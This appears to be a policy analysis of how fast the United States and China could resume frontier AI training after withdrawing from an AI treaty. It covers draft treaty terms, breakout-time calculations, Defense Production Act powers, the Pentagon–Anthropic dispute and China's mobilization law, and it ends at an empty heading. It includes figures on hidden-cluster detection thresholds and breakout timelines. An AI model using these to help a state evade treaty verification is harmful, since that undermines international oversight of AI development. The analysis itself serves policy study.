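# State Command over Industry and the Speed of AI Mobilization in the United States and China

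## What would a country have to rebuild after leaving an AI treaty?

Under an AI arms control treaty of the kind researchers have drafted since 2025, the United States, China and perhaps other countries would agree not to train AI models beyond a set size or level of ability. They would do so mostly out of fear that companies will otherwise build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. No such treaty exists. If one did, a member might later leave it, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The balance between the United States and China would then depend partly on how quickly each could resume training.

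Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Thousands of specialized chips process a large body of data and adjust the weights a little at a time, and engineers measure the size of the run by counting arithmetic operations. Frontier training aims to match or surpass the best existing models. A country's capacity for it consists of chips, power, buildings, fast networks between the chips, software, the weights of earlier models to build on, and staff who have done it before. Inference, which means using a finished model to answer questions or write code, runs on much the same hardware. This overlap makes treaties hard to draft, because a country can give up training and still keep many chips suited to training busy on permitted work.

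A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computation used to train a model, or on the number of chips in one place. Arms treaties usually let members withdraw after a notice period, during which the limits still apply. Breakout is a party's return to forbidden training, and breakout time runs from the decision to leave until the country has trained a forbidden model. Breakout can be open, after an announced withdrawal, or secret, when a government stays in the treaty and cheats. A government that cheats can use only the chips it can hide, while one that has withdrawn can openly use everything it owns, limited only by retaliation and by physical and organizational constraints.

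### The draft agreement of 2025

How much a country would have to rebuild after leaving an AI treaty depends heavily on the treaty's text. The fullest text so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It sets out the articles of an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, slightly less than was used to train near-frontier models as of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24.

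The draft also restricts where chips may be kept. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 10^15 operations a second. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared data center open to inspectors, and parties have 120 days to move their chips into such centers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the rule by accident. The drafters estimate that a hidden cluster of that size would need two years to reach the cap. A run a thousand times larger would take it about 2,000 years.

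The treaty lets large data centers stay in place under their private owners and keep serving existing models, so most of the hardware needed to break it remains installed and running. A site with 100,000 H100s, working at 40 percent of their rated speed, would exceed the cap in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that this makes breakout too quick, but accept the risk to keep today's AI services available. As precautions, the treaty's governing council may limit yearly chip production to prevent countries from stockpiling for a breakout, and owners must switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors cannot determine.

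The withdrawal article is much harsher. A party may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, as under older arms treaties, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that time it must send its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a council-approved custodian abroad, or permanently disable them. Other members may still impose sanctions on it afterwards, sabotage its projects or, as a last resort, attack them if it moves toward superintelligence. The council decides by consensus and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could apparently veto the arrangements for its own chips while withdrawing, a possibility the article does not address.

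A country that obeyed the treaty would end the year with power stations, buildings and engineers, but almost no chips. Scher and colleagues guess that rebuilding might take "a decade or more" under a stricter treaty, in which governments scrapped everyone's existing chips and the supply chain behind them. A country that left this treaty lawfully would be in a similar position, because the draft presumes that members refuse to sell chips or chipmaking tools to outsiders.

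A great power probably would not obey the withdrawal rules. By its own account, it would be leaving because its supreme interests were at stake, and North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and built bombs despite sanctions. The drafters acknowledge this difficulty and mention stronger measures that negotiators could add: kill switches that let each side shut off the other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a license, or data centers in third countries. Without such measures, the text allows for a breakout time of perhaps a decade for a country that leaves by the rules, but only months for one that ignores them.

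### Plan A

In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, Washington and Beijing strike a deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario on July 9. The nonprofit, which earlier wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, offers Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing hardware, and all new training stops for a time. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules that require companies to publish their algorithms, though not their weights. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes how the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them into data centers that both sides audit. A ceiling on capability then rises at the same rate for both countries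 until a second pause in the mid-2030s, when models are about as capable as the most gifted people.

Using the scenario's own figures, Tom Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the world's computing stock would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 under this plan, and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal failed in those years and the hardware survived, a country that left would have almost nothing to rebuild.

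In the scenario, the deal is designed so that the new data centers would not survive its collapse. China builds its data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the rival's forces, and the chips run only while the rival keeps sending them an encrypted signal. Only the reserves that countries keep in storage would remain, in the pre-deal proportions of 80 percent American, 8 percent Chinese, and 12 percent for everyone else. The United States would therefore restart with a ten-to-one advantage over China, compared with less than two to one in the scenario's 2040.

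Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. A government that caught its rival cheating would have to give up its own data centers too, and the threat would work only if both sides also lost their chip factories and much of their new industry. Davidson adds that presidents change and public support for a pause may fade, so later leaders may fear the technology less than the signers did. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan gives the two governments no actual decision procedures.

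Both proposals focus more on catching members that cheat in secret than on stopping a member that leaves openly. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find data centers of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. A commenter defending Plan A in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. A country that left openly would not have this disadvantage.

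### What survives

| Part of capacity | After years under a treaty | At exit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Usable but aging | Removal or destruction possible under both proposals |
| Power | Intact where inference continues | Intact at home |
| Buildings | Intact | Lost if they stand abroad, as in Plan A |
| Networks | Possibly slowed to block training | Lost along with the chips |
| Software | Nearly frozen under the 2025 draft, public under Plan A | Intact |
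| Model weights | Older models still in use | Intact unless the parties agree to delete them |
| Staff | Scattered, out of practice | Free to return |

Chips decay fastest. Scher and colleagues put their useful life at only a few years, so a country leaving after a decade would depend on whatever replacements the treaty had let it buy. The need to rebuild networks is easier to overlook. Training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, and the 2025 draft lets inspectors restrict those links, so a country might leave with half a million working chips and still have to rewire them for training.

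The same drafters estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical employees, with a core in the hundreds that matters most. Their draft bans much of the research these people do and has inspectors track where they work afterwards. Engineers can come back, but a team that has not run a large training job for eight years will presumably make mistakes that a practiced team would avoid.

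### The critical path

Much of the rebuilding can go on at once, so adding up the time for every part would overstate the delay. What counts is the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date:

breakout time = decision + the slowest of (chips, power, buildings, team) + training run

"Decision" here means the time a government needs to turn its choice into orders and money. If chips take three years and buildings take one, finishing the buildings in six months does not shorten the overall rebuilding time.

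The length of the run follows from simple division:

run time in seconds = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, together perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. A run of 10^27 operations on them takes 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. With 500,000 chips it takes about 58 days, if the network is fast enough to maintain the same utilization. At 700 watts each, the chips alone in the larger cluster need about 350 megawatts. The formula leaves out the experiments before a big run and the repairs during it, so real projects take longer.

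The most useful figures on construction time are in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which asks how long a notice period should be. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that has enough chips to train at the cap and is starting to build a site for them. Members need to be free of the limits before that country catches up. The fastest frontier data center so far took about 4 months to build, and the fastest planned build for a gigawatt site is 12 months. Finke uses the shorter figure and recommends 4 months' notice.

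The recommendation assumes that the cap is roughly what one American data center contributes to a current frontier run, that construction gets no faster, and that members can neither prevent nor foresee an outsider's buildup. The last assumption would fail if chips were monitored well. If there were no capable outsider, Finke would include no withdrawal clause. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

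Finke's reasoning is about protecting members against an outsider. Between the United States and China, a notice period would have another purpose, which is to give the remaining country time to respond, so a longer period would be better. But the country leaving can also use that time to prepare. If it already had 500,000 H100s installed and began a 58-day run when a four-month notice period ended, it would finish about six months after giving notice. If it first had to build a site, and started the 12-month construction when it gave notice, it would need about fourteen months.

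### The Iran deal

The idea of designing an agreement around breakout time comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least one year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice an attempt to build one and respond. It limited Iran's stock of enriched material and its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

In September 2026 a proposal for an AI pause borrowed this design. It would set the limits so that a skilled and well-funded team needed two to three years to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI, such as systems that improve themselves without human help or enable biological attacks. The margin is this wide because estimates are so rough that a projected three years might turn out to be one. Negotiators could lengthen the time by allowing fewer chips or only weaker models. The proposal also favors deleting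 the weights of some of the strongest existing models.

The analogy with the Iran nuclear deal has limits. A strong AI model speeds up work on its successor, whereas half a bomb's worth of enriched uranium does not help to enrich the other half. Iran also had no bomb when it signed, while the United States and China already have the chips, the weights and the people. A training run on 500,000 H100s takes 58 days, so a treaty would struggle to keep breakout time at one year unless it removed hardware. The one-year target also did not save the Iran deal, which by Alexander's count barely lasted two years.

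### Where state command comes in

State command is a government's ability to make firms, utilities and builders change what they do, through orders, ownership, money or pressure. China's party-state (the Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) has more direct means of doing this than Washington, which relies on a mix of emergency law, procurement and private investment. This difference affects breakout time only if it shortens the slowest step or the run itself.

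If five rival companies each owned 100,000 H100s, each would need about 290 days to complete the example run alone. A government that could make them pool their chips might have the model in 58 days. It might also give a data center priority for electricity or move construction crews between sites. These powers would not help much if the chips had left the country under the 2025 draft's withdrawal article.

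The United States and China have not come close to agreeing on terms like these. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026).

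## What can the US government order companies to do?

The US government's broadest standing power over companies is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 to equip American forces for the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles survive. Title I lets the president prioritize defense orders and allocate goods, Title III funds industrial capacity, and Title VII defines terms and lets the government collect information from companies. The Act defines national defense to include energy production, space, stockpiling and critical infrastructure as well as weapons. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021) argues that the law also reaches AI, although its drafters had steel and tanks in mind. Baker, a former chief judge of the highest US military court, wrote the paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

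If the United States left an AI treaty, these powers would affect how quickly the government could turn the decision into orders and money, and who got scarce equipment first.

### Rated orders

An agency uses Title I by attaching a priority rating to a contract, under Commerce Department rules in title 15, part 700, of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rating combines a grade with a program code. In DO-A1, for example, DO is the grade and A1 is the code for military aircraft. The order must give a specific delivery date, not just "as soon as possible", and be signed by someone authorized to place it. The contractor and each supplier below it must put the same rating on their own orders for parts. A company making a navigation system under a DO-A3 order, for example, has to use DO-A3 when it buys the semiconductors.

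DO orders come before all unrated work, and DX orders come before DO. The Pentagon places about 300,000 DO-rated contracts a year, by Baker's count. A DX rating needs the approval of the secretary or deputy secretary of defense. If a company cannot otherwise deliver a rated order on time, it must delay unrated orders, even those ready to ship. The Act protects the company from contract claims over those delays.

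Suppliers have fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the government can demand an answer within twelve hours if a hazard is imminent, or six if it has already occurred. It is unclear whether a rival's return to AI training would count as a hazard.

A company must normally accept such an order. It must reject a delivery date it cannot meet and offer the earliest date it can. A new order may not displace an earlier one of the same grade. The company may refuse if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item or service. It may also refuse orders for things it makes or acquires only for its own use, provided it has filled no orders for them in the past two years. The Commerce Department can override any of these grounds.

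Construction has extra restrictions. Contractors generally cannot use a priority rating to obtain building items unless the construction project has its own rated order or an agency gives specific authority. A data center would therefore generally need its own rating before its builders could get equipment ahead of other customers. Contractors always need the Commerce Department's permission to use a rating for copper raw materials, sand, gravel or crushed stone. Separate Energy Department rules cover energy.

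### The allocation power

Title I also lets the president allocate goods, services and the use of facilities on whatever terms and to whatever extent the president thinks national defense requires. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires companies to accept and comply with every such order. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. Read literally, Title I might allow a president to assign every large AI cluster in the country to one project.

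Baker finds no clear case of the power being used after the Korean War, apart from the designation of civilian aircraft for military airlift, and suspects that its broad wording makes presidents hesitate. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, a president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met. Companies would probably sue, and Baker expects them to argue, among other things, that the power has lapsed through disuse.

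### Money and information

Under Title III the president can make or guarantee loans, buy goods, promise to buy them, and pay subsidies. Loans and guarantees totaling more than $50 million require written notice to Congress, and purchases or subsidies above that sum require an act of Congress. But the president can waive these requirements in a national emergency, or by finding that a shortage would severely impair national defense, and presidents of both parties have done so fairly regularly, as the Congressional Research Service reports in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

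Even with a waiver, Title III spending is limited by the money in the DPA Fund. The fund can carry over up to $750 million in uncommitted money from one year to the next, in addition to new appropriations. Congress added $1 billion in July 2025. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal 2027, mainly for munitions, chemicals and minerals.

The Trump administration's energy program gives some idea of the pace. In March 2026 an executive order let Energy Secretary Chris Wright offer DPA incentives to producers. In April the president found that natural gas capacity and grid equipment, including transformers and transmission lines, were essential to national defense, and used the waiver for each finding. By June the Energy Department had set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal. In October it offered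 up to $50 million for power lines serving Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York.

The power-line project should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in two years, less than the 350 megawatts that the chips alone would draw in a cluster of 500,000 H100s. The announcement came six months after the presidential finding, even though the government used every statutory shortcut. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) also notes that several announcements coincided with close races involving Republican candidates. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties now use the law to subsidize favored industries. A president trying to restart AI training quickly would find others also seeking money from the fund.

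Title VII of the Defense Production Act is easier to use. Under it, the government can require companies to answer surveys and can subpoena their records if necessary. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, relied on this power to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. In a restart, officials could use it to learn which company had which chips and how they were connected, although a treaty that required data centers to be declared would already have given them much of that information. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, too little to deter a large AI company. Title VII also allows competitors to make voluntary agreements, with some protection from antitrust law.

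### Ordering a restart

Suppose the government wanted the run of 10^27 operations that takes 58 days on 500,000 H100s.

Cloud time would probably come fastest. Amazon and Microsoft already rent out computing power, so they could not refuse on the grounds that they don't supply it. Under a DX rating, they would have two weeks to reply and would have to displace unrated customers if necessary to meet the delivery date. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, the run would cost about $1.4 billion. The exemption for chips a company keeps for its own use is a bigger obstacle than the price. A company that had never rented out its chips could refuse the order entirely. One that had rented out a tenth of them would have to provide roughly that share, unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise. Placing rated orders with several providers also would not combine their separate data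 centers into one fast cluster.

The government could also buy chips. In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Dodge (2024) argues that the president could buy GPUs, such as the H100, under Title III and use Title I to have those orders filled first. The president would have to find that the chips were essential to national defense, that the market would not supply enough of them, and that Title III was the most practical remedy, or waive those findings. A priority rating would then cover chips that the seller had finished but not delivered.

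Dodge's sums are small compared with the cost of frontier training. A few hundred million dollars would buy thousands of H100s at up to $30,000 each. The full $750 million carryover would buy 25,000, and the example run would take more than three years on them. Buying 500,000 would cost $15 billion, so Congress would have to appropriate the money. American ratings also do not bind foreign factories, and Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan.

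A rating would help less with transformers, which convert grid power to a voltage a data center can use. Manufacturers build the large ones to order and keep few finished units that the government could divert. The rating would move the government's order up the production schedule and make some utility wait longer, but it would not speed up production.

The government would find it harder to get access to chips already installed in private data centers, because a rated order to Nvidia does not cover chips it has already sold. For those, the government would need to use its power to allocate facilities. Baker would reserve that power for emergencies, such as an AI breakthrough that gives another country a decisive security advantage. If a rival openly withdrew from a treaty, a president might conclude that such an emergency was close.

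None of this would clearly oblige a company to train a new model. After years under a treaty, an AI company could argue that it does not provide frontier training as a service. Federal emergency agencies, however, have taken the view that the DPA can make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. Baker thinks the law's text leaves this open and urges Congress to settle the question before a crisis rather than leave it to the courts during one.

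The government could not conscript the researchers either, because Title I expressly excludes contracts of employment. Agencies can hire experts outside the normal civil service rules, but Baker put their maximum pay at $207,000, when leading technology companies were offering new computer science PhDs up to $600,000. Title VII also allows executives to serve the government without pay. In practice, the government would have to contract with the companies that employ the researchers, and any researcher could still resign.

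### Constitutional limits

The original Act also let the president requisition property and control wages and prices, but Congress allowed those powers to lapse in 1953. By then the Supreme Court had ruled that the president could not seize steel mills without authorization from Congress.

In April 1952, with a steel strike hours away, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president needed authority from Congress and did not have it. The DPA of the time let the government take property with compensation, but the government had considered the procedure too slow. Truman returned the mills, and the steelworkers struck for 53 days. The case took eight weeks from seizure to judgment, about as long as the example training run, so a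 legal challenge to a restart could matter even if the government eventually won.

Modern courts also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court recently relied on this doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Orders that demand priority for existing goods are safe, since Congress plainly authorized them. An order that placed all the country's AI companies under one federal project would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

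The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Baker reads the DPA as never forcing a company to accept less than fair market value, though it is unclear how to set that value in an emergency. Courts usually settle compensation afterwards, so this limit would make a restart more expensive but not necessarily slower.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon came close to testing Title I on an AI company. Anthropic's defense contract barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the government would invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

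Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, reduces the dispute to two legal questions. One is whether the Defense Production Act lets the government compel a company to provide something it does not make, or only to redirect existing products on new terms. The other is whether a given demand is for an existing product or a new one.

If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that the model's weights and abilities would be the same and only the terms would change. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the broad allocation language favors the government in this case but doesn't guarantee that it would win.

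Retraining Claude to remove its safeguards would look much more like a new product. In a similar dispute a decade earlier, the FBI asked courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a federal magistrate judge in New York refused. The DPA gives the government a stronger legal basis than the older statute did in that case, but forced retraining would raise the unsettled question of whether a company's choices in training a model are protected speech. An order to train a new frontier model after a treaty would face the same difficulty about new products, though it might avoid much of the free speech objection if the company kept control of the model's values.

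The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which hurts a company's defense business instead of compelling its services. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, but a federal appeals court upheld it 2–1 on September 25, and on October 13 the company asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). A California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

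The threat may have mattered more than any order would have. By the February meeting, other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth needed only a credible threat, not a victory in court.

### Stopping and building

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them to return on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode and judges that Washington now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that same month had disclaimed one.

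A company can obey a prohibition almost at once, whereas an order to build, as in the energy program, has to wait for an appropriation, a spare factory and new staff. Judging by the evidence from 2026, Washington stops companies more easily than it makes them build.

The Pentagon's hundreds of thousands of rated contracts qualify that conclusion, because they show that the government routinely makes companies deliver things they already produce. The cases from 2026 also come from one administration, and most involve one AI company that was unusually willing to resist. AI companies released from a treaty would probably be eager to train, because their rivals would be. The government would then have less need to compel them, and would first help by lifting its own prohibitions, which takes only a signature. Its powers to compel would matter mainly for diverting equipment from other customers.

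### Emergency contracts

A willing company still needs a contract. In normal times agencies invite competing bids, and a large purchase can take many months. When delay would seriously harm the government, an agency can award a contract to a single company without competition and write up its reasons afterwards. A letter contract lets the company start work before the two sides agree on a price. They normally have about six months to agree, and spending is capped until they do.

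The Pentagon also makes heavy use of other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. They are mainly used for research and prototypes, but a successful prototype can lead to a production order without a new competition. Title III purchases have similar freedom because, as Dodge points out, the statute allows them "without regard to the limitations of existing law." With these tools, the Pentagon could plausibly sign a rated letter contract for cloud time within days of a decision to leave a treaty, if it had money it could lawfully spend.

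Congress often fails to pass budgets on time. The stopgap law that Trump signed on September 2, 2026, keeps most programs at the previous year's funding level until December 11. Until then, GovConWire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), the Pentagon may not start producing anything that lacked production funding in fiscal 2026 or earlier, or raise production rates beyond what fiscal 2026 funding can sustain. More generally, agencies may not begin projects that had no appropriation the year before. This ban would very likely cover a government training cluster if nobody had budgeted for one while the treaty was in force. Some spending could begin even under a stopgap, because the $1 billion that Congress put into DPA purchases in 2025 remains available until September 2027. For the rest, Congress would have to grant an exception, as it did for submarines and wildfire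 suppression in the September law.

### An expiring law

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times. Extensions used to last several years. After a six-year extension ran out, the law lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress revived it until January 30, 2026. The annual defense policy act then extended it to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The September stopgap extended it again, to December 11, through a one-sentence amendment in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

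As of December 3, Congress had not acted on that deadline. That day, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward a package combining another stopgap with the defense policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). Both kinds of bill have carried DPA extensions in the past year, so the package would be a natural place for the next one. The new stopgap would probably run into February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

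A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act for longer, to September 2031, and narrow Title I. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. A president could use the priority powers only during a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would restrict ordinary use more than a restart, since presidents can declare a national emergency by proclamation. The bill would also abolish the Title III waivers, but purchases above the threshold would no longer need an act of Congress, and the fund could carry forward up to $2 billion instead of $750 million. By mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

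If the DPA lapsed just as the United States was leaving a treaty, the government would still have some priority powers. The Act's provisions on liability and voluntary agreements never expire. An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, lasted through the Gulf War's entire air and ground campaign. On January 8, 1991, days before the bombing began, President George H. W. Bush delegated separate priority powers under the Selective Service Act and related statutes to the Commerce Department, and the Code of Federal Regulations still lists them. Those statutes mainly serve the armed forces, so a lapse would harm a civilian training project more than one run by the Pentagon.

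## What can China's party-state order companies to do?

China's party-state relies less on emergency law than Washington does, because it can already influence companies through ownership, appointments, money and licensing. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a RAND Corporation study (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), counts 18 instruments of industrial and technology policy and groups them into five channels.

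| Channel | Main instruments | Possible use in a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal | Subsidies, tax breaks, research money, government purchasing | Paying for the run |
| Financial | State investment funds, targeted bank credit, stock market rules | Financing chips and buildings |
| Real economy | Land, energy, industrial zones, rules for foreign investors | Sites and electricity |
| Party-firm | State-owned firms, party organizations, small state stakes, official "champion" titles | Direct instructions |
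| Overseas | Belt and Road projects, technical standards, control of investment abroad | Little |

Since about 2022, tighter local budgets have led Beijing to rely more on mandates, which leave companies and banks to bear the cost. Direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchasing have leveled off or fallen. DiPippo and colleagues leave open whether this shift is more efficient or just adds unfunded obligations. If AI training restarted, local governments might receive orders they could not afford to carry out.

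### The mobilization law

The closest Chinese counterpart to the Defense Production Act is the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010. The legislature revised it on August 28, 2026, and the revision took effect on October 1, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). Most of the law's compulsory powers begin only after the state has decided to mobilize, whereas an American agency can place a rated order at any time.

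党建网, a website of the party's propaganda department, published the new text of the National Defense Mobilization Law in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on general or partial mobilization when the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission propose it, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat calls for an immediate response, the cabinet and the commission may act before the legislature decides and report to it at the same time, so legislative procedure would not delay a restart.

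The 2010 law, translated in Lexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010), covered threats to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security. The revision added "development interests", a phrase broad enough to include falling behind in AI. An Institute for the Study of War briefing, cited in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, argues that the words "direct threat" probably let Beijing invoke the law short of war. Those words were already in the 2010 text, so the addition of "development interests" is better evidence for that reading. Global Times' *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), an editorial in a state newspaper, rejects the claim that the revision lowers the threshold for war.

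Under the April 2026 draft, in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), any government from the county level up may requisition civilian facilities, equipment, premises and other materials once mobilization has begun and stockpiles cannot meet the need in time. Military units say what they need, and the local government takes the property, registers it and gives the owner a receipt. Homes and household necessities are exempt. Afterwards the government must return the property in working order and pay "fair and reasonable" compensation for anything lost or beyond repair, and for direct economic losses.

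This wording would cover a data center and the chips inside it. It might not cover model weights, which are neither equipment nor materials in the usual sense.

The final law adds expropriation to the title of the requisition chapter. In Chinese law, requisition is temporary use, while expropriation transfers ownership. China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) already provides compensation for direct losses from both, so expropriation does not appear to be a new power, although Domino Theory presents it as one. Because the compensation is for direct losses, a cloud company that lost its customers during a requisition probably could not claim the profits it would have made later.

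Article 49 of the new law is the provision most like a rated order. Once mobilization begins, companies with military research or production tasks must deliver on time, and their suppliers of energy, equipment, technology, data and software must serve them first. The state compensates the producers for direct economic losses. The article applies to goods for military use, so officials would have to classify an AI training run as military work to invoke it, but they could presumably do that easily.

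Companies that refuse are given a deadline. If they miss it, they are forced to comply and may be fined, though the draft doesn't specify amounts. The draft also requires men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform "defense service", with no age limit for some specialists. But that service consists of supporting military operations, relieving war damage and keeping order, so it is a poor fit for AI research. If the government wanted engineers to work longer hours, a clause allowing "special working systems" inside companies would be more useful.

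Beijing has apparently never declared a national mobilization under this law. Doing so would alarm other countries and the Chinese public, and the party-state has quieter ways to do most of what a restart requires.

### State firms and their executives

State companies run nearly all of the power grid and the telephone networks, and they dominate heavy construction. The party's Organization Department chooses the heads of the largest state companies, many of whom rank as vice ministers and may later move to a ministry or a province. In November 2004 it moved the chiefs of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom into one another's jobs, although the three companies were competitors and had shareholders abroad. Because their next posts depend on the party, these executives have a strong reason to connect a data center when told to.

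DiPippo and colleagues find that Beijing reserves upstream, capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries for state firms and leaves fast-moving fields, including AI, mostly to private ones. This division suits a restart reasonably well. The party-state has the most direct control over electricity, land, fiber and construction crews, and the least over the few hundred people who know how to train a frontier model.

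### Private firms

Private companies have party members too, and Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for party organizations to work. Party committees vary widely in influence. Some mostly run study sessions, while others have a senior executive as secretary.

The party-state also takes small stakes, known as golden shares, that give it more influence than their size suggests. In 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and named one of its three directors. A director can see plans early and object to them. Officials have mainly used the stakes to supervise online content, and there is little public evidence that they have used one to direct engineering work.

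Regulators have more immediate influence. A public AI service in China must register with the authorities, and officials can summon executives for an informal talk, called *yuetan*, without opening a case. In November 2020 they summoned Jack Ma and other leaders of the payments company Ant Group, and a day later the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. Alibaba, Ant's affiliate, paid a fine of 18.2 billion yuan the following April. After cases like these, executives are unlikely to start by questioning the legal basis for a regulator's request.

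These methods work best for stopping something, as American export controls did with Anthropic's models. A regulator can withhold a license until a company agrees to train a model, but it cannot easily tell whether the engineers are doing their best.

### State money and DeepSeek

Bank loans remain the main source of corporate finance in China, and the state owns the largest banks. The government also invests through guidance funds, which pool public and private money to buy shares in favored industries. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, describes technology investors as heavily dependent on state-backed money and notes a debate over whether this discourages risk-taking. DiPippo and colleagues write that corruption, short time horizons and rules about where money may go have weakened the local guidance funds. They do not expect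 tighter supervision alone to fix these problems.

The AI company DeepSeek closed its first external funding round in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round himself and kept control of the company, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

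The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined large technology investors in a round of nearly $16 billion. If DeepSeek was worth at least $50 billion before the round, its investors together bought less than a quarter of the company, and the state's share was smaller still. A stake of that size would give the state information and a claim on future profits, but probably not control. Officials who wanted DeepSeek to change its plans would have more success using licensing, credit and access to chips.

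### The new national system

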